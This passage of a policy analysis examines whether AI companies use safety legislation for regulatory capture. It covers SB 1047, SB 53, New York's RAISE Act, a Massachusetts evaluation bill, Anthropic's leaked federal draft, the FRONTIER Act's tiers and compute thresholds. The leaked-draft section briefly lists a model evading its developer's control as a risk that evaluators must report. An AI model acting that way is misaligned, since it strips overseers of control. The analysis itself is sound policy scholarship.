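Only three interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. An executive at an American think tank said that AI companies were not yet using regulation to gain lasting protection against competitors, because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That reason no longer holds. Anthropic is now a listed company, and state laws identify the developers they cover by annual revenue of at least $500 million. An economist argued instead that regulatory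 barriers to entry did not matter when a training run cost a billion dollars. This argument has held up better, although such barriers could still matter to a small firm that adapts someone else's model.

A former congressional staffer described a motive that falls between the two kinds of capture. A large company might want the law to copy its existing practices, which would make the law weak for that company and expensive for everyone else.

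The counts measure what a small group of informed people believed after the interviewer showed them a list of possible answers. The companies had no chance to explain themselves, and most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured. But several interviewees had seen lobbying that never reaches the public record, and Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Industry also employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, when their number rose by 120%.

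### Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act gave companies their first large opportunity to influence a binding law on general-purpose models. In 2022, a year before Altman asked the US Senate for licensing, OpenAI urged European officials not to treat such models as high-risk in themselves. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies also tried to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the level of computing power above which a model counts as advanced.

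Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official known for criticising the technology industry. After co-founding Mistral, a French startup that releases open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify), he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from the law. As a newcomer facing a fixed cost, Mistral had an obvious reason to want an exemption. But if its models were as capable as those of the companies that had to comply, the exemption would have weakened the law as well as helped competition.

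California's SB 1047 was a better test of classic capture. The 2024 bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to prepare safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Few startups could spend that much. If the leading companies had wanted a costly rule to protect them, they could have supported the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Andreessen Horowitz did too, arguing that it would harm startups and open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

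Anthropic took a middle position. It asked legislators to remove from the bill a proposed state oversight body and most penalties for unsafe practices that had not yet caused harm. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei gave his own account in a post on X on 7 December 2026. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), printed a full translation of the post. He said he had concluded that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, but that all of them loathed it and Anthropic was then too small to count.

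Amodei says he spent hours a day for several weeks reading the bill, asking companies about their objections and drafting alternative versions. He also read public choice economics, the field that grew up around theories like Stigler's, to see whether the capture charge was sound. He decided that capture was real in some industries but that the way critics applied it to AI made almost no sense. By his account, the other companies came close to softening their opposition but still found the amended bill too strict. An investor also threatened Anthropic to make it oppose the bill outright.

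His account would explain why the company weakened the bill and then supported it. But someone defending that record could be expected to say the same thing, and only the other companies could confirm how close they came to accepting the compromise. Even if he is wrong, nearly every large developer opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the industry was trying to shut out startups with costly rules.

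The same disagreement continued over SB 53, which California enacted in 2025. Critics call the law diluted. Amodei says Anthropic contributed an earlier, stronger draft, and that the bill's author compromised to make at least one other large company neutral. Shortly before the bill passed, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had made comparable commitments to the federal government or the EU. Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects and weakened its safeguards. Weaker whistleblower protections would suit any developer, large or small, but that does not show which companies, if any, asked for them.

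New York also weakened its RAISE Act before enacting it. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. The companies' role in those negotiations is poorly documented, but the political campaign against the bill's sponsor was public.

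### Money in the 2026 elections

Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those it considered hostile. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. In August 2025 the firm and other donors, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that started with more than $100 million. It campaigns for a single national framework in place of separate state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta, which had released many of the best-known open-weight models, set up its own committees to influence state elections.

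Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei describes this spending as an attempt to counter Leading the Future, a network that opposes separate state rules. According to these early figures, the network had at least five times as much money as Anthropic gave.

Donations are imprecise evidence of which rules a donor wants, because a donor backs a whole candidate and not a particular clause. Money spent against state rules fits corrosive capture, although the donor may sincerely prefer a single national rule. Anthropic's donation fits sincere concern, but it would also fit classic capture if the candidates it helped wanted rules that covered startups. The state laws Anthropic has supported count against classic capture, because their main duties do not apply to small developers.

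Brockman's opposition to separate state rules in 2025 would also be consistent with his call for limits on superintelligence in November 2026 if he wanted the federal government to set those limits. But his joint proposal with Altman did not mention a role for government, and Leading the Future had already spent heavily to discourage the states from acting.

### The dispute over Massachusetts

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill with a section on frontier models. Its backers wanted the most stringent state safeguards in the country, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). An independent evaluator would assess the catastrophic risks of each leading lab's frontier models every 120 days. The results would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development, according to a Chinese news summary,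 *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (中财网, 2026). The section covers only labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to disclose safety incidents and protects whistleblowers.

Anthropic supports the proposal, arguing that the industry should not assess its own safety. OpenAI says such frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could help prevent the harms in question. It would prefer every state to follow Illinois, which requires one audit a year. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google sided with OpenAI.

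The two systems differ in scope as well as frequency, and OpenAI favours the Illinois one, which gives outsiders less to judge. An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a lab follows its own safety guidelines, so a lab with undemanding guidelines could pass easily. A Massachusetts evaluator would assess whether a model could contribute to a disaster that kills or injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property.

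Its objection may still be sincere. Even a few weeks' delay to a tool that finds software flaws could leave many systems exposed. But the state could not stop development, so any delay would have to come from the evaluation, and a lab could shorten it by giving evaluators early access.

The proposal exempts startups, so Anthropic's support for it is good evidence against the idea that the company wants to burden them. The rule would also bind Anthropic, though it might cost Anthropic less than it costs its main competitors, because Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. A critic could therefore apply the theory of raising rivals' costs, with OpenAI and Google as the rivals. The former congressional staffer's remark about companies that want the law to copy their own practices fits this case well. But if the evaluations are useful, the public benefits from them however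 they affect competition among these three very large companies.

The rule is also less severe than the dispute suggests. The maximum fine is $3 million, about two days' revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. A lab might gain more than that by releasing a model a week earlier. The prospect of publishing a bad evaluation might deter a lab more than the fine.

The proposal may never become law. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) explained that the state House passed its version of the economic bill without any rules for frontier models. A committee from both chambers has been trying to reconcile the House and Senate versions since 30 July. If the chambers do not pass an agreed text by 5 January 2027, the bill lapses, and the senators who want the evaluations will have to start again.

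### Anthropic's leaked federal bill

When Amodei called for binding federal rules in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. But on 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, and safety advocates considered it far too weak.

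The draft applied to frontier models, with a computing line of 10²⁵ operations and a revenue test of $500 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, described how it would work:

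1. Independent evaluators would periodically assess a lab and its frontier models. They would register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves, and the labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.
2. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The listed risks were a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control, and the likely harm had to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured.
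3. To block a model, the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's. The court would decide every question without deferring to either of them. An order could stop the model for 45 days.
4. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.
5. The law would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. State laws on child safety and some other subjects would remain.

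Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. That bill would require evaluators to be licensed. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that evaluators who certify themselves would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected to the draft's court procedure, which told judges to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it in use. The department would still have to prove that the danger was imminent and large enough, but threats to 60 people and to 60 million would both pass that test, and the draft did not tell judges to give the larger threat more weight. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder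 than it is now to get a court order restricting a frontier model, since states would lose their power to act on catastrophic risk. How much the public would lose depends on whether a state court would ever have issued such an order.

The rule against setting standards might matter more over time. If a new model could defeat the usual tests, neither Commerce nor the states could require better ones. Only Congress could change the requirements. Hashim considered this indefensible for Anthropic, given how fast it expects AI to improve. But he thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research.

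Judged by the table's predictions, the draft looks much more like corrosive capture than classic capture. It exempted small developers, kept audits cheap and made it hard for the government to act against a leading lab. It was not capture in the full sense, because Congress has not adopted it. Hashim suspected that Anthropic was protecting itself after hostile treatment by the Trump administration. That would be an understandable reason to want judges involved, but the same procedure would also protect a reckless developer from a justified order.

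### Anthropic's reply

An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the text, telling Politico that it represented the framework the company had promoted since June. "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," the spokesperson said. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, then said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

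The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied. He accepted that nobody circulates a bill containing everything they want. But a company that circulates a draft is telling legislators what it would settle for, and he feared that this draft would become the starting point for negotiations.

In his post of 7 December, as 凤凰网科技 reproduced it, Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes: Anthropic had packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and the preemption clause was too broad. He wrote that he had not read the draft because it was a quick attempt to help interested offices, not a serious effort to pass a law. He said it was not even the opening of a negotiation. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on Anthropic's policies.

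Amodei also defended the use of courts. He argued that an agency that can block models at will may never develop a rigorous procedure and may end up approving too much. An agency that has to justify its decisions, for instance to a judge, must collect evidence and apply consistent standards, so a rule that sounds lenient can be strict in practice.

The argument is plausible, but it supports judicial review in general better than it supports this draft. If an agency could issue a temporary order and the developer could appeal, the agency would still have to justify itself to a judge, and the model would stay off the market in the meantime. Under the leaked draft, the model could stay in use while the government made its case. For a risk that is imminent by definition, that difference could matter more than the quality of the agency's reasoning. An agency can also be required to explain its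 decisions without making courts ignore its expertise or barring it from setting standards.

Amodei also argued that the leak should not outweigh the rest of Anthropic's record. He pointed to its work against federal preemption in 2025 and 2026, its support for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and its part in passing the Illinois law. He promised the company would support bills, or propose amendments to them, depending on how well they matched the five principles in his November essay.

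Much of that record is public, and it sets Anthropic apart from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which have more often opposed strict state bills. The leaked draft is still important evidence because Anthropic did not write it for the public. Political feasibility does not explain the draft well, since a stronger bill was already before the House when Anthropic last edited the text in late September. Amodei describes the draft as a rushed translation of the June framework, which would explain why it lacks ideas from his later essays, but would less easily explain why it included a procedure that made the government's task harder.

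### How preemption can turn a floor into a ceiling

The minimum wage shows what preemption can do. The federal minimum stayed at $7.25 an hour for more than 15 years after 2009, but many states required employers to pay much more. They could do so because the federal law sets only a floor. If Congress had forbidden states to set their own minimum wages, $7.25 would have been the most any state could require.

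The same change could happen to AI audits. Suppose a federal law requires one audit a year and Massachusetts requires an evaluation every 120 days. If the federal law only sets a minimum, a lab covered by both has to meet the stricter Massachusetts rule. If the federal law overrides the state's, the lab only has to do one audit a year. It may choose to do more, but extra safety work would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

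Congress has considered several versions of this trade. Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 as "far too blunt an instrument". In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft in September offered more in return for overriding state laws, with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models.

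Federal safety duties and preemption of state rules are usually paired for a political reason. During an earlier attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill, LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, explained that supporters would need the votes of about seven Democratic senators. They would therefore have to attach some substantive federal policy. A company that dislikes state rules may reasonably accept a modest federal duty in exchange for getting rid of them. Until the preemption clause is known, a company's support for a federal safety mandate is therefore ambiguous evidence, because the company could mainly want the state rules removed.

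There are respectable arguments for a single national rule. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quoted the policy analyst Matthew Mittelsteadt's objection that 50 different state transparency laws would be burdensome and might make models harder to understand. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation of new technology, described a choice between a "transparency-only federal floor" and intrusive state rules with audits and criminal penalties. But the federal rule Chilson describes can replace those state rules only if it also bars states from setting stricter requirements.

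Differing state rules create duplicate work, but under SB 53 and the RAISE Act most of it falls on large developers, because the main duties in those laws don't apply to small ones. A large developer that asks Congress to override frontier safety laws is therefore asking mainly for relief for itself and its closest competitors, though other state AI laws may apply to startups.

Weinberg argued in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that states working in parallel will discover problems and solutions that a single regulator would miss. He would have Congress set minimum standards for dangers such as those to national security and human survival, and let states go further. The drawback is that some states will choose badly, and companies will have to comply with bad rules until those states correct them.

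How much a preemption clause lowers protection depends on what it covers, how long it lasts and whether anyone can update the federal rule in the meantime. A three-year override of laws on one subject, with an agency that can raise the federal standard, is much less risky than a permanent one with fixed requirements. In June, Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Anthropic's own draft then proposed to override those laws while forbidding the Commerce Department to set standards. Amodei now wants federal law to act "mainly" as a floor, which could still allow it to override some state laws. Congress could accept one federal report in place of similar state reports and leave states free to require stricter tests, which would spare companies duplicate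 paperwork without lowering protection.

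## Which developers do the laws reach, and do size thresholds protect small firms?

The state laws on frontier models, Anthropic's leaked draft and the main bill in Congress all spare small developers most of the compliance work. These exemptions could answer much of Sacks's objection, since exempt startups don't have to comply. How well they protect small firms depends on the coverage threshold, meaning the level of computing power, revenue or spending above which a law applies to a developer.

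### Where five laws and bills draw the line

American laws start with a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, set at 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado traced this figure to the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, issued before any model on the market had crossed the threshold. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the first to cross it, in February 2025.

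A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs roughly $140 million on Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard choice for training in 2024, and a run of 10²⁵ costs about $14 million. An H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the larger run takes about 70 million hours of chip time, priced here at $2 an hour. Newer chips do the same work for less.

| Law or bill | Status | Basic duties | Heavier duties |
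|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Those that also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | Same line as California | Same line as California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | Same line as California | Same line as California |
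| EU AI Act | General-purpose rules in force since August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in the House of Representatives | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Two higher tiers, set by revenue and AI spending |

New York's law originally had a further test, a training cost of at least $100 million, and covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Of the three state laws, only SB 315 requires outside audits. These begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier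 AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The EU has no revenue test for its heavier duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A small company is more likely to cross this threshold than the other four, because a startup with one good funding round can pay for a $14 million training run. Sacks's complaint about a 10²⁵ threshold is therefore stronger against the European law than against Anthropic's draft, which also had a revenue test.

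The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one of its cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September. But Mark (2026), in *No AI regulation until next year*, reported on 16 September that the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, would not commit to a date and thought a vote might have to wait until 2027. If the bill has not passed when a new Congress meets that January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

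### Which companies meet the tests today

The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that the Illinois law covers. A June draft of the federal bill used the same computing and $500 million revenue thresholds for its audits, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) added xAI and Google DeepMind to the list. The state laws count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which are companies under common control. Google DeepMind is therefore covered through its parent, and Meta would be covered if it trained a model above the computing threshold. A startup would lose its exemption if it sold a controlling stake to a company of that size.

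The state laws also apply to developers based elsewhere if their models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm counted only a handful of models above 10²⁶ operations, but the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

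The projection counts models, not companies, and a leading lab can release several models a year, so 200 models might come from a few dozen developers. Most of the newcomers would owe only the basic duties until their revenue reached the size threshold. The number of companies that must pay for an audit could therefore stay small even if the number of frontier models grows quickly.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

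The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts developers into three tiers. A company in a higher tier must also meet all the requirements for the tiers below it.

1. A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started to. It must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
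2. A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. It must publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework, and register with the department for a fee.
3. A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. It must retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess a developer's safety measures. The IVO reports at least every six months on whether those measures are adequate.

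The dollar amounts are three-year totals, so a company could enter the middle tier with average revenue of $17 million a year, far below the state laws' threshold of $500 million a year. But it would also have to spend an average of $333 million a year on AI, which few startups could do. Daniel Parshall, founder of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, estimated in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* that about five companies would be in the top tier.

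The table applies the tests to some invented companies.

| Company | Largest model (operations) | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of hospital software | 10²² | $20 million | $5 million | None |
| Startup with its first frontier model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $30 million | $400 million | Basic |
| Growing lab | 3 × 10²⁶ | $60 million | $1.2 billion | Large |
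| Established lab | 10²⁷ | $20 billion | $30 billion | Very large |
| Lab with no product | 5 × 10²⁶ | None | $6 billion | Basic |
| Lab with unusually efficient training | 8 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | $4 billion | None |

The first four results are what the bill's sponsors would want. The last two are harder to defend, because both companies have billions of dollars to spend on precautions and could build very capable models.

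### Why spending replaced revenue

The June draft would have required even less of the lab with no product. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer under the draft. The main duties, including audits, began at $500 million a year. A company that had raised billions from investors and trained a frontier model would have had no duties if it had not started selling.

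Parshall called this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence had a reported value of $32 billion and little on its website. The July bill removed the revenue test from the basic tier and added spending tests to the higher ones. The bill counts spending however a company records it, so a developer cannot avoid a threshold by recording a training run as a long-term investment rather than a current expense.

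The sponsors emphasised small firms. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin praised the research and development spending test for letting smaller innovators avoid unnecessary paperwork. Such spending is also a better guide to what a company might be able to build than revenue, which measures what it can afford to pay from its sales.

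The change closed only part of the loophole, because the higher tiers still require a developer to meet both the spending and the revenue thresholds. A lab that spent $6 billion over three years but earned less than $50 million would owe no safety framework and no audit. If it used its model only internally, it would not have to publish a report on the model either, since that duty begins with release. It would have to report critical incidents and little else. Adding any frontier developer that spends perhaps $3 billion to the middle tier, whatever its revenue, would cover such a lab without affecting small companies.

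The spending test also counts money spent on security and evaluation. A company that had spent $995 million and then paid $5 million for extra safety tests would enter the middle tier because of those tests. The effect is small, but it gives a company near the line a reason to delay the work the law is meant to encourage. Congress could leave security and evaluation spending out of the total.

### What compliance costs compared with training

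The usual evidence that rules burden small firms more comes from financial audits of ordinary companies. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while the largest paid 13 cents. AI audits would probably also cost small firms more relative to their revenue, because much of the cost of an AI audit is fixed too.

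Existing estimates of what AI rules cost companies are a poor guide to the burden on frontier developers. The AI Act requires companies that make high-risk products, such as hiring software, to have a quality management system, which a 2021 study for the European Commission estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up. That could be a serious expense for a company with ten employees but would be trivial for a frontier developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of producing frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

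Outside testing of a frontier model could cost much more than a quality management system. A hypothetical $10 million audit would add 1% to a $1 billion training budget and 10% to a $100 million one. For a firm that spends $5 million adapting an existing model, the audit would cost twice as much as the project.

A spending threshold limits the cost of an audit as a share of a company's spending. If the audit costs F and the law applies only to companies that spend at least T, that share cannot exceed F ÷ T. In the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, T averages $333 million a year, so a $10 million annual audit would cost a company at most 3% of its AI spending. In the top tier, the same audit would cost at most 0.3%.

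The audit looks more burdensome when measured against revenue. A company that has just entered the middle tier may earn only $17 million a year, and a $10 million audit would take about 60% of that. Its investors already pay for nearly everything else and could pay for the audit too, but it would be a visible cost while the company is trying to show that it can make money. The heavier duties in the state laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the same audit would take less than 2% of that.

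The dollar amount also understates how much more compliance costs newcomers than leaders. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Such laws cost the leaders little extra because they already do most of what is required, while a company that reaches the threshold later has to catch up. Thresholds postpone this disadvantage until the newcomer is larger but do not remove it.

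### How concentrated would the market be without a mandate?

There were few frontier developers before any of these laws existed. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several can.

In a hypothetical example, a model costs $1 billion to train and 10 cents of computing for each task it performs. A developer that sells 1 billion tasks has an average cost of $1.10 per task, while one that sells 10 billion has an average cost of 20 cents. The larger developer can charge 50 cents per task and make a profit of 30 cents, but the smaller one would lose 60 cents per task at that price.

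The $10 million audit adds 1 cent to the small developer's average cost and a tenth of a cent to the large developer's, so the gap between them grows from 90 cents to 90.9 cents. The audit does favour the larger company, as Sacks said fixed costs would, but that company's existing advantage from training costs is a hundred times as large.

Vipra and Korinek listed other barriers unrelated to safety law. Data, computing power and skilled researchers are scarce, and a company that has made one foundation model can make another for less than a new company could. They also noted that large technology companies had invested in the leading labs, including Microsoft in OpenAI and Alphabet in Anthropic. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, which cost much less to train.

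So far the frontier has not become a monopoly. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies there in 2025. Customers may value differences between models more than the simple cost example allows for, and investors have been willing to fund several expensive rivals at once. Critics of mandates can still fairly say that a market this concentrated has few firms to lose. But safety rules did not cause the concentration that existed before them, so the damage a mandate does is measured by how many fewer competitors there are with the rule than there would be without it.

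Vipra and Korinek argued that if only a few companies can survive at the frontier, the case for minimum standards of safety and reliability becomes stronger, because customers have less power to punish bad products by going elsewhere. Critics of mandates rarely mention this argument. Vipra and Korinek also suggested that regulators might have to treat the leading developers somewhat like public utilities. But utilities are a classic setting for regulatory capture.

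Exempting smaller companies works against the leaders' advantage. A law that reaches five large companies could help a sixth, at least until it grows.

### Stopping just below the line

A threshold can also give companies a reason not to grow. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress required listed companies to have an outside auditor examine their financial controls, but regulators kept postponing the requirement for companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that some of the exempt companies had an incentive to stay small, and that the exempt companies as a group invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders than comparable firms.

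An AI company close to $500 million in revenue would face a similar choice. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $50 million in sales to pay for a $10 million audit. It would therefore make more profit at $499 million in revenue than at any level between $500 million and $549 million.

This would matter most to a slow-growing company. If a company's revenue doubles every year, it goes from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks, and no sensible investor would want it to stop growing to avoid an audit. A lab might still delay its first sales to stay under the FRONTIER Act's much lower $50 million threshold, particularly if investors are happy to keep funding research.

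Companies have more leeway with the computing threshold, because they can disagree about what to count. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust a model after its main training. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations in the main run and devoted 15% of its total computing to later adjustments would reach about 1.06 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold.

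Other items are less clear. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether developers should count the computing power they use to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that they restart from an earlier point. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to generate data and 8 × 10²⁵ to train on it. The law covers the model only if both amounts count. States could also answer differently, so the same model might be a frontier model in New York but not in Illinois.

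The Frontier Model Forum, a group that several leading AI companies set up, has recommended not counting recomputed work or discarded branches of training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) objected that this would let developers exclude substantial parts of their work from oversight. If that objection is right and a legislature adopted the forum's method, the result would be a small case of corrosive capture through a technical definition that few voters or politicians would read.

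Outright concealment is less likely. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to risk getting caught lying to the government about it. That argument is reasonable for fraud, but it doesn't cover companies that exploit an unclear definition, because they can do so without lying.

### Costs that reach exempt firms, and firms that grow into the law

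In *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the FRONTIER Act for focusing on a handful of companies and leaving the rest of the industry alone. But those companies may pass some of the burden on to their customers. A developer that must report a critical incident within 72 hours has good reason to require every business customer to report problems to it within 24 hours. It might also demand records of how customers use the model, or make them pay any fines their conduct causes.

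A large bank can negotiate the contract terms an AI developer sets, but a five-person startup usually has to accept them. AI contracts already cover audit rights, incident notice and the division of risk. The law firm McGuireWoods told clients that most companies would fall outside the federal draft, but also advised them to tighten their contracts on these points. Some of these terms are worthwhile, such as incident notice, because a developer cannot report an incident it does not know about. A legislature could limit the rest by specifying what a developer may ask of customers and forbidding it to pass on its own fines.

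After the first year following enactment, the FRONTIER Act would give a fast-growing company 90 days from first qualifying as a large developer to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. The department would apply the tests at the start of every month. A company can usually predict when its spending will reach $1 billion, but one successful product could bring in $50 million in revenue in a few weeks.

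Ninety days may be enough to write a document, but it is a short time to find a qualified auditor if the established labs have already booked the few that exist. The bill provides for a possible shortage in the top tier, where the duty to retain an IVO does not begin until a year after the government licenses one with room for a client. It sets no such condition for the middle tier's annual audits, where a shortage would do more damage. Congress could extend the same protection to those audits, or give a newly covered company a full year to complete its first one.

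The registration fee could also burden newcomers less. The bill requires large developers' fees to cover the cost of running the register, but it does not specify how to divide that cost. If the register costs $5 million a year and ten companies share it equally, each pays $500,000. If fees were proportional to AI spending, a company that spends $333 million a year would pay much less than one that spends $10 billion.

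### When training becomes cheaper

Fixed compute thresholds become outdated because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose the number of operations needed for a dangerous ability falls by two-thirds each year, from 3 × 10²⁶ today. After one year, a developer could train a new model with that ability using 10²⁶ operations, without exceeding the American threshold. After three years, training would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and cost about $15 million, even at the H100 prices above.

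This has already happened with less worrying abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed to OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only months after o1's release, and whose training probably took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models also improve when they have more computing power to answer a question, which a training threshold does not count. Distillation can also keep a capable model below the threshold, because training a small model on a large one's outputs can reproduce much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

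Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers instead of individual models. A law could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing power, and cover all its risky work, including small models and internal systems. The FRONTIER Act partly does this through its spending tests, but a company must still train a model above 10²⁶ operations before it enters any tier, so the efficient lab in the table has no obligations under the Act despite spending $4 billion. Even a test based only on spending would miss a small company that developed a dangerous capability cheaply.

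A fixed threshold covers more ordinary models as computing power becomes cheaper. Maldonado described the result as a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Exempting harmless models that use a great deal of computing power would require raising the threshold, but covering dangerous models that use little would require lowering it.

### A threshold that can only go up

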